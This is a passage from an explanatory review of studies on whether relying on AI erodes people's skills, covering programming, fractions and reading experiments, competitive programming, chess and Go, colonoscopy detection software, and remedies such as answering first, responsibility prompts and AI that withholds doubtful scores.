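Programmers who used the AI to understand Trio scored about as well as those without AI, while those who used it mainly to finish the tasks scored far worse. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

Another experiment suggests that learners may take in little of an AI's work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code immediately afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. In a later test, 41% of the AI users could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Students who can't remember their code probably didn't think about it much, although remembering a line is not the same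 as being able to program.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble stopping the comparison group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what happens immediately after people lose access to AI. They recruited 1,222 members of the public for three online experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. In the first experiment, everyone attempted 15 fraction problems. One group could use GPT-5 for the first 12. The model had been given the solutions, so participants could ask it for the answers. They then lost access without warning for the last three problems. The second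 experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

| Final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the AI group. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in the repeat experiment could be due to chance.

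The participants can't have forgotten fractions in ten minutes, so they may have been trying less hard. The skipping supports this, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But skipping doesn't explain the whole gap. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group in the repeat still solved about 79% and the comparison group 83%. The comparison group had also just worked through 11 similar problems by hand, which was useful practice.

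In the repeat experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification. The two sets of participants had done about equally well before using the AI, but on only three easy problems, so they may still have differed in ability.

Doctors might also try less hard on days when CADe is off, as some researchers suspect happened in Poland. But doctors have much stronger reasons to keep trying than volunteers who earn about three dollars regardless of their answers.

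These experiments and the software trial were too short to show that experts' skills decay. The sessions lasted from about 15 minutes to a little over an hour. In the practice model from earlier, an expert who starts at a skill level of 0.90 and stops practising loses only about 0.0001 in an hour. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

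### Years of practice for programming contests

Yao studied competitive programming, in which contestants write short programs to solve set problems. The study used records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where anyone can practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Little prevents Codeforces users from using AI. Two international competitions, the ICPC for university teams and the IOI for school pupils, hold their finals in person and cut contestants off from outside help. Yao identified the Codeforces users who had reached either final.

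Yao couldn't see who used AI, so looked for patterns that AI use might produce. Someone who submits AI-written code should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick corrections after an error. Skill is probably not the main cause of these patterns. Programmers who were improving might also show them, but before AI tools arrived, more skilled users were slightly less likely to do so.

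Among users who had not reached the finals, those with stronger signs of AI-style practice improved less after the release of ChatGPT. Users whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, when the average gain was about 300. The link was strongest among people who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared. There was no clear link among those who had started before 2019 or among finalists.

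In the ICPC finals, where contestants worked without AI, those who had started in the AI era and whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-style habits were in teams that did slightly better. A shift of one standard deviation was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved than the same shift among contestants who had started before 2019. AI-era contestants' teams solved 4.8 problems on average.

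Yao's explanation is that AI can either replace practice or support it. People who let AI solve their practice problems rarely become good enough to qualify, so most of those who reach the finals have used it to learn. This is plausible, but someone who relied on AI in practice and still qualified may just have been unusually talented. Yao adjusted for contestants' earlier ratings, which only partly deals with this problem. The result for AI-era contestants is also based on only 67 people and on scores for teams of three, not individuals.

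It is also uncertain how much the habits are due to AI. They did not change abruptly when ChatGPT appeared, and the difference between older and newer users was largest on problems that AI handled badly. The users who improved less were still improving. Yao calls the shortfall "erosion" but says the word refers to skill that never formed, not skill that decayed.

### People who got better

Chess players have trained with strong computers for decades. Yao cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka which found that this training raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. An 11-point gain would raise a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. Most of the gains went to lower-rated players, and players at world-champion level did not improve.

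In Go, even professionals seem to have improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved after programs became stronger than any human. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves. Because the study compares periods, it can't fully separate the programs' effect from other changes in how professionals trained.

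Students can also learn from AI in a single session. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI while studying did better on a later test without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Some students broke the rules during the first test, and the estimated gain ranged from 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations depending on how the researchers excluded them.

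Call-centre workers seem to have kept some of what they learned too. Yao describes a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which workers who had been using an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. Some of the improvement may have come from their extra time in the job.

The results for less experienced doctors are mixed. In colonoscopy, Orzeszko and colleagues found that doctors performed better later after training with CADe, but the Norwegian trial found little lasting gain. Yao also cites Sundaresan and Güler's study of hospital emergency departments, in which staff improved more slowly with experience if their department had adopted a tool that recommended decisions.

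### Did they answer before seeing the AI's answer?

Chess and Go players may not consult a computer during a game, so they choose every move themselves and can compare their choices with the computer's afterwards. They therefore practise the whole task and get detailed feedback on it. They don't need much self-discipline to work this way, because cheating in a tournament can end a career.

Other people learned from AI without first attempting their own answer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of learning experiments, reports that students' gains were concentrated among those who had the AI explain concepts. Students who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had the AI. In the Trio trial, the two programmers with the highest average quiz score let the AI write the code first, then asked questions about it until they understood it.

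An experiment on legal reasoning had a similar result. Participants acted as law-firm associates, and one group used AI from the start to make sense of unfamiliar legal sources. According to the study's abstract, quoted in the blog Centennial Man (2026), this group later did better than the comparison group on a related task where neither could use AI.

Working first did not always protect people either. In the Trio trial, the programmers who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code had the lowest scores. According to Midwest Frontier AI, the comparison group in the legal experiment used AI only as a final editor. When everyone used AI to revise their memos, the revisions improved weak memos but made strong ones worse. Regression to the mean could explain part of this, but people with good drafts also had the most to lose by accepting the AI's changes.

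All these comparisons are hard to interpret because people who use AI thoughtfully may differ from those who don't. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem in a high-school mathematics experiment by randomly assigning the kind of help students received. Yao reports that students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades in practice and 17% lower grades in an exam without AI. Students whose AI tutor gave hints also did better in practice, and their exam grades were not lower.

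The hints left students to work out the answer themselves, which is probably what matters most. Answering before seeing the AI's answer can have the same effect on experts if they make a serious attempt. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first and carefully works out why it is right may also learn something, but won't have practised searching the scan unaided.

### Asking people whether their skills have declined

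Surveys in which people report their own decline are much weaker evidence than tests. In a 2014 survey, the accountants would probably have said that their skills were fine. People can also overlook gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students who had used AI did better on the test but did not rate their own knowledge any higher.

Self-reports are sometimes accurate. In the Trio trial, the programmers without AI said they had learned more, and they also scored higher on the quiz. But they were describing a task they had finished minutes before. Judging how a skill has changed over several years is much harder, especially for someone who hasn't used it without help.

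Surveys also tend to lack a comparison group, so they can't show whether AI caused what people report. Shen and Tamkin mention surveys in which frequent AI users had weaker critical thinking, and point out that such studies may not capture cause and effect. People who already find a kind of thinking difficult may use AI for it more often.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates several of these problems. The researchers surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 volunteers, some of whom joined or left between rounds. They report a 2.7-fold rise in one way of combining AI with other sources, but this was an increase from three users to nine. Participants also solved mathematical problems, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 32 percentage points.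 On the hardest problem, fewer than half answered correctly, and most of those who were wrong thought they were right.

Good results with AI can also mislead people about how well they would do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people consistently performed better with AI than they later did without it.

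## Whether the skill is worth keeping, and what keeps it

If software does part of a job better than people do, people may not need to stay good at that part. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that American health leaders disagree about this. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System, recalled worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they don't need to, because the newer methods can deal with many of those complications. Eric Poon of Duke Health was more concerned. He said clinicians are already uncomfortable when the AI is unavailable, and that part of his job is to work out which skills they need to retain.

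Chehade's example suggests that people can safely let a skill go if they don't need it to check the new method or to recover when that method fails. Surgeons don't need open surgery to check whether a keyhole operation is going well. It was a fallback for when keyhole surgery failed, and it mattered less once keyhole surgeons could handle their own complications. Doctors still need to be able to spot polyps themselves, both for the days when CADe is off and to find the polyps that the software misses when it is on.

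UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises a different argument, by the physicians Parsons and Rodman. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but say that doctors must stay accountable for treatment because AI can't take on the risk or own the outcome. Doctors who keep only the treatment decision still need to be able to assess a diagnosis, because otherwise they are poorly placed to judge the treatment that follows from it. The accountants in northern Europe were in a similar position, legally responsible for reports they could no longer check.

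### How often the AI must be on for patients to gain

For colonoscopy, a simple sum shows how much the fallback matters. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which CADe raised the ADR by 8.1 percentage points. The figure matches Hassan and Repici (2023), in *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy*, who count 21 trials, with an ADR of 44.0% with CADe and 35.9% without. The Polish study found that doctors exposed to CADe lost 6.0 points when it was off. If p is the share of procedures done with CADe, the average ADR changes by

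8.1 × p − 6.0 × (1 − p)

This is positive when p is more than 6.0 ÷ 14.1, or about 43%. The table applies this calculation to 1,000 patients and shows how many of them the doctor finds an adenoma in.

| Share of procedures with CADe | Extra patients, CADe on | Patients lost, CADe off | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 48 | −32 |
| 43% | 35 | 34 | about 0 |
| 80% | 65 | 12 | +53 |
| 99% | 80 | 1 | +80 |

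At a hospital that uses CADe almost all the time, the days when it fails therefore do little harm on average. Doctors who use it more might lose more skill, but even this would hardly matter at 99% use. Even if they found nothing without CADe, they would miss findings in about three more patients per 1,000 overall, because only 1% of procedures would be done without it.

The loss of 6.0 points is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the break-even share could be anywhere between 16% and 56%. A change in the patients may also explain much of the fall. In the Norwegian trial, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear loss among experienced doctors, but they found no gain from CADe either.

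The 8.1-point gain may be an overestimate. If the comparison doctors in the trials had already used CADe and lost 6.0 points as a result, CADe would add only 2.1 points to what doctors achieved before they first used it. The break-even share would then be 74%. In the Polish centres, the ADR with CADe on was 3.1 points lower than before the centres adopted it, so on those figures alone, patients were worse off however often doctors used it.

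Other studies disagree about the gain. Zhou cites a larger meta-analysis of 44 trials, with more than 36,000 patients, that found almost the same gain in ADR, from 36.7% to 44.7%. But when Zhou's own hospital tried a CADe system for three months, the ADR was 40.1% with it and 41.8% without it. That difference could be due to chance, and the unit did not keep the system.

The study of US Veterans facilities provides a rough check on the whole calculation, because its figures average procedures with and without CADe. If doctors there used CADe in 80% of procedures, the expected rise is 5.3 points. The facilities with CADe gained about five points relative to the others, but a gain of six points with CADe on and no loss with it off would fit that result equally well. The study therefore supports the claim that patients as a group benefit, but doesn't show that doctors lost any skill.

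A one-point rise in ADR also does not mean an equal improvement in health. Hassan and Repici found that CADe did not increase the detection of advanced adenomas, and that doctors using it removed an extra 0.18 harmless polyps per colonoscopy. But the larger meta-analysis found advanced growths in slightly more patients with CADe (12.7%) than without it (11.5%). Zhou reports that the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against CADe in 2025 because the evidence about cancer and deaths was so uncertain.

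The sum's most important omission is the AI's own errors. Suppose CADe marks 950 of 1,000 polyps. If the 50 it misses are no harder to see than the rest, a doctor who notices 90% of polyps unaided will find 45 of them, and one whose skill has fallen to 50% will find 25. The number that neither the doctor nor CADe finds therefore rises from five to 25, even though the software is working. Trials in which doctors had only recently started using CADe would not reveal this, because their skill would still have been intact. The case for keeping the skill therefore depends more on how many AI errors a skilled expert still catches than on breakdowns.

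### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, for example, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to Dyrda (2026) in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*.

There is very little evidence on how experts who use AI can keep their skills. Sánchez searched for direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI and found only the Polish study. The other colonoscopy studies add evidence, but none compared results with and without a remedy. Researchers have mostly tested whether remedies make people more accurate while the AI is on.

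| Remedy | Tested for accuracy on the day | Tested for keeping experts' skill |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Yes, with no clear gain on average | No |
| Scheduled work without AI | Not its purpose | Only indirectly, with conflicting results |
| Regular tests without AI | Not its purpose | Only indirectly, in people who had stopped practising |
| Rotating the delegated sub-tasks | No | No |
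| Assigning responsibility | Yes, with a gain under one rule | No |
| Hints or criticism instead of answers | Yes, mostly combined with full answers | No, though hints protected students' learning |
| Withholding doubtful output | Yes, with mixed results | No |

### Answering before the AI does

The software can enforce this remedy by hiding its result until the expert has recorded an answer. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying whether such "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think for themselves before they can rely on a machine, prevent deskilling. Answering first did not clearly improve immediate accuracy for either the veterinary radiologists or the physicians diagnosing from written cases, and it took the physicians longer.

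The better argument for this remedy is that experts keep practising the whole task at no risk to patients, who still get the AI's help afterwards. Each first answer is also made without assistance, so a hospital that stores and scores these answers can track each expert's skill without separate tests. The scores would probably slightly understate that skill, since the experts know that help is coming.

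Scoring might also discourage token answers. An expert who enters the first plausible diagnosis just to unlock the AI's answer follows the rule but gets little practice, and the time-stamped record would show how quickly they answered and what they got wrong.

CADe can't wait for the doctor to write down an answer, because the camera is moving, but it could delay each mark by a second or two to give the doctor a chance to notice the polyp first. Nobody seems to have tested how this affects doctors' skills, and the danger is that a polyp may leave the picture before the mark appears.

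### Working without AI on purpose

One way to try to preserve a skill is to practise it regularly without automation. The FAA encouraged pilots to fly by hand, and the researchers who interviewed Canadian endoscopists recommend regular AI-free work for early-career doctors. Doctors at the Polish centres were in effect already doing this, because the detection AI was off on some days, but their adenoma detection rate without it still fell. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and they did not get worse.

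If the Polish fall was real, alternating days with and without AI may be a poor way to prevent it. Doctors who are used to waiting for CADe's marks might carry that habit into the next day, and single days without AI might not give them time to lose it. The Norwegian doctors stopped using CADe completely for months and showed no clear loss. Longer blocks without AI may therefore work better than single days, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

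AI-free work also harms some patients, because doctors miss adenomas that AI would have helped them find. Suppose a hospital uses CADe in every colonoscopy except the 1% when it breaks down, and now schedules another 10% without it. If CADe adds 8.1 points to the adenoma detection rate, doctors would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 1,000. Even if the practice completely prevented the 6.0-point loss during breakdowns, it would save fewer than one of those detections. On these figures, the schedule is worthwhile only if the practice also helps doctors using CADe find adenomas in at least seven more patients per 1,000.

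Experts can avoid most of this downside by practising on recorded cases. A radiologist could read a batch of old films each week without AI and then check the confirmed diagnoses, getting feedback sooner than with real patients. Recorded colonoscopies give doctors practice at spotting polyps, which is the part of the work CADe takes over, but not at aiming the camera.

### Measuring what people can do alone

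Regular measurement would have exposed the accountants' ignorance years before their software disappeared. Many endoscopy units already collect suitable data. Zhou's unit monitors each doctor's ADR, detection of serrated lesions and withdrawal time, and helps those who find less. A unit with CADe could monitor unassisted skill in the same way if it recorded whether the software was on during each procedure. The Veterans study did not record this.

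ADR is too noisy to track one doctor's skill. A unit would need about 820 of a doctor's unassisted colonoscopies from before a fall and 820 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4% at the usual 5% significance level. A doctor who did 40 every three months, roughly the Polish rate, would take five years to complete each set. A unit can use ADR to monitor its doctors as a group, but it would detect an individual's decline much too late.

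Test clips with known answers are more efficient. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of polyps doctors notice would take about 290 polyp clips on each occasion, or a little over an hour at 15 seconds a clip. The test would also need clips without polyps, so that doctors could not score well by reporting one every time. Good results would show that doctors can still spot polyps, but not that they do so in routine work.

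Testing may help preserve skill. In Tatel's analysis of people who had stopped practising, an earlier test during the break slowed the loss of accuracy. But nobody has shown this for professionals who use AI, and a yearly test is very little practice. It is mainly useful for helping a hospital identify which people, and which sub-tasks, need more practice.

### Rotating the delegated work

Experts could keep some practice at everything by changing which sub-task they delegate. In the practice model used earlier, suppose an expert has five sub-tasks and delegates a different one each month. Skill at a sub-task falls from 0.90 to 0.81 during the month it is delegated, then recovers almost completely before it is delegated again. If the expert switched sub-tasks once a year instead, skill would fall to 0.27 during each year of delegation. Frequent rotation should therefore preserve skill far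 better, although the expert delegates the same share of the work in both cases.

Rotation needs several AI tools, or one that can do several parts of the job. An endoscopist with only CADe can hand over just one sub-task. Rotation also means doing some work by hand that the AI does better, so it can harm patients in the same way as AI-free days. No study in medicine appears to have tested it.

A hospital needn't rotate every task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists features of a task that should affect how people delegate it, including how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can undo it, and how hard the result is to verify. Work that is easy to check, such as converting measurements into a standard format, could go to the AI permanently. A search of an unmarked scan is hard to check, and a missed cancer can do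 irreversible harm, so an expert has much better reason to keep practising such searches. The proposal does not report an experiment, and its framework is for allocating work safely in general.

### Telling people who is responsible

Hospitals and lawmakers can also change who is held responsible for an error. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association has proposed distinct responsibilities for doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. A randomised trial suggests that how responsibility is presented to doctors can change their answers.

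In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), 96 licensed physicians, in four groups of 24, each diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, they could revise their own.

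A control group received no rule about responsibility. The other groups read a statement of how responsibility was divided between the physician and the AI's developers, and saw prompts about it as they worked. Under the "full" rule, the physician was responsible for everything, and under the "equal" rule, the physician and the developers shared responsibility. Under the "dynamic" rule, physicians saw a reminder of accountability specifically when they disagreed with the AI.

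| Rule | Share of final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 0.717 |

Physicians under the dynamic rule got about 1.25 more cases right out of ten than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 2.07), and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Making physicians fully responsible had no detectable effect, which suggests that telling experts the final decision is theirs isn't enough. But the groups were too small to rule out a gain or loss of nearly one case in ten.

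The initial diagnoses were about equally accurate in all four groups, so the rules affected what physicians did after seeing the AI's answer. Both the equal and the dynamic rule led physicians to agree with the AI more and revise more often, so it is puzzling that the equal group did worst and the dynamic group best. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility equally made physicians less careful, but they did not measure this. They also don't report separate results for when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which would show whether physicians under the dynamic rule were better at telling good advice from bad or happened to accept more good advice.

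All four groups answered first, so the trial can't show whether answering first is worthwhile. The dynamic rule depends on it, though, because software can't detect a disagreement unless the physician has recorded an opinion. The rule takes little time, but Liu and Wu warn that people may stop noticing the prompts after a while. The physicians worked through ten cases in an online simulation and never had to diagnose without AI afterwards, so the trial provides evidence about their accuracy during the simulation, but not about whether the rule preserves any skill.

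### Assistants that ask, criticise or hold back

A conversational assistant could do some of this itself, for example by asking for the user's view before giving its own and then criticising what the user says. If a physician suspects pneumonia, the assistant might reply that the patient has no fever and that one blood result doesn't fit. The physician would then have to find a better diagnosis. This leaves more of the reasoning to the physician than if the assistant supplied a list of diagnoses.

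The closest evidence that criticism from AI protects learning comes from the school mathematics experiment, in which an ordinary chatbot harmed students' later exam grades but a tutor that gave hints did not. The patent lawyers who improved after three months had a tool that could either write drafts or criticise theirs, so we can't attribute their improvement to criticism alone. Researchers did not test in either case whether criticism stops an established skill from fading.

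An assistant that asks for the physician's diagnosis first may anchor on it, a problem that hiding the AI's answer avoids. To reduce this risk, the software could have one copy of the model analyse the case alone and another discuss the physician's reasoning. The assistant's criticism can also be wrong, and it takes longer than an answer, so a busy expert may tell the assistant to skip it and just give the answer.

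Tomašev and colleagues propose a related kind of friction for AI agents that carry out delegated work. An agent would challenge a request, or ask a human to verify it, when the request looks safe but the context makes it ambiguous. They want to stop mistakes from spreading down a chain of agents, but an assistant could use the same approach to ask for an expert's own judgement only where it matters, which would take less time than asking in every case.

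A stronger measure is to have the AI withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong. It then can't mislead anyone, and the expert has to do the work. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 US clinicians who treat hospital patients for acute respiratory failure, a dangerous difficulty in breathing. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which can occur in any combination and are each treated differently.

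Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the AI scored all three conditions for every patient. For the other 134, it withheld scores likely to do harm and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message could appear whether or not the AI had predicted that the patient had the condition.

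The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. They hid every wrong score and some correct ones, which made up about 11% of the hidden scores. A real system would have to estimate which of its scores are wrong, so it would withhold more good advice, show more bad advice, or both. The table covers only decisions where the AI's score was wrong or the researchers had marked it for withholding.

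| | No AI | Harmful scores shown | Harmful scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores recovered some of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. It prevented nearly all the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong scores, and significantly more often than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing score to mean that the condition was absent. One radiologist in the chest X-ray experiment seems to have interpreted the lack of boxes on a film the same way.

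The comparison between clinicians who saw the harmful scores and those who didn't is more reliable than the comparison with unaided work, because clinicians were assigned to those two groups at random. Everyone did the unaided cases first, so tiredness or boredom could account for part of the later errors. When scores were withheld, clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before missed treatments at a rate only two points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for the rest. Training might solve the problem if experience explains this difference, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and more older people.

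Nobody measured the clinicians' skills afterwards. Withholding the AI's opinion might help preserve them, because it gives experts practice at cases that are difficult for the AI, where their skill is most needed. Any protection would weaken as AI improves and withholds less often, because experts would get less practice. In the practice model, an expert who works unaided on 10% of cases settles at a skill of 0.47, and one who does so on 1% settles at 0.08.

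### What a developer says about reliance

AI developers have started to publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that its Claude models should not encourage reliance that goes against a person's real interests. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said that they want to improve their own abilities.

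This standard is sensible for users who know what they want, but it is harder to apply to an expert whose skill is fading unnoticed. A radiologist who asks for a draft report at the end of a long shift has probably not mentioned wanting to stay able to write one, and might endorse the reliance without knowing how it affects their skill. The hospital may also care more than the radiologist about keeping the skill. It could say so in its instructions to the assistant, and have the assistant ask trainees for their own reading before offering one.

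Anthropic says it uses the constitution at various stages of training, including to produce some of the material Claude learns from. This should influence how Claude responds, but only tests of users' unassisted work can show whether they keep their skills. The constitution also has no bearing on CADe, which draws marks on a video and doesn't hold conversations. For an endoscopist, the hospital's choices about when to show those marks and how often to switch them off matter much more.
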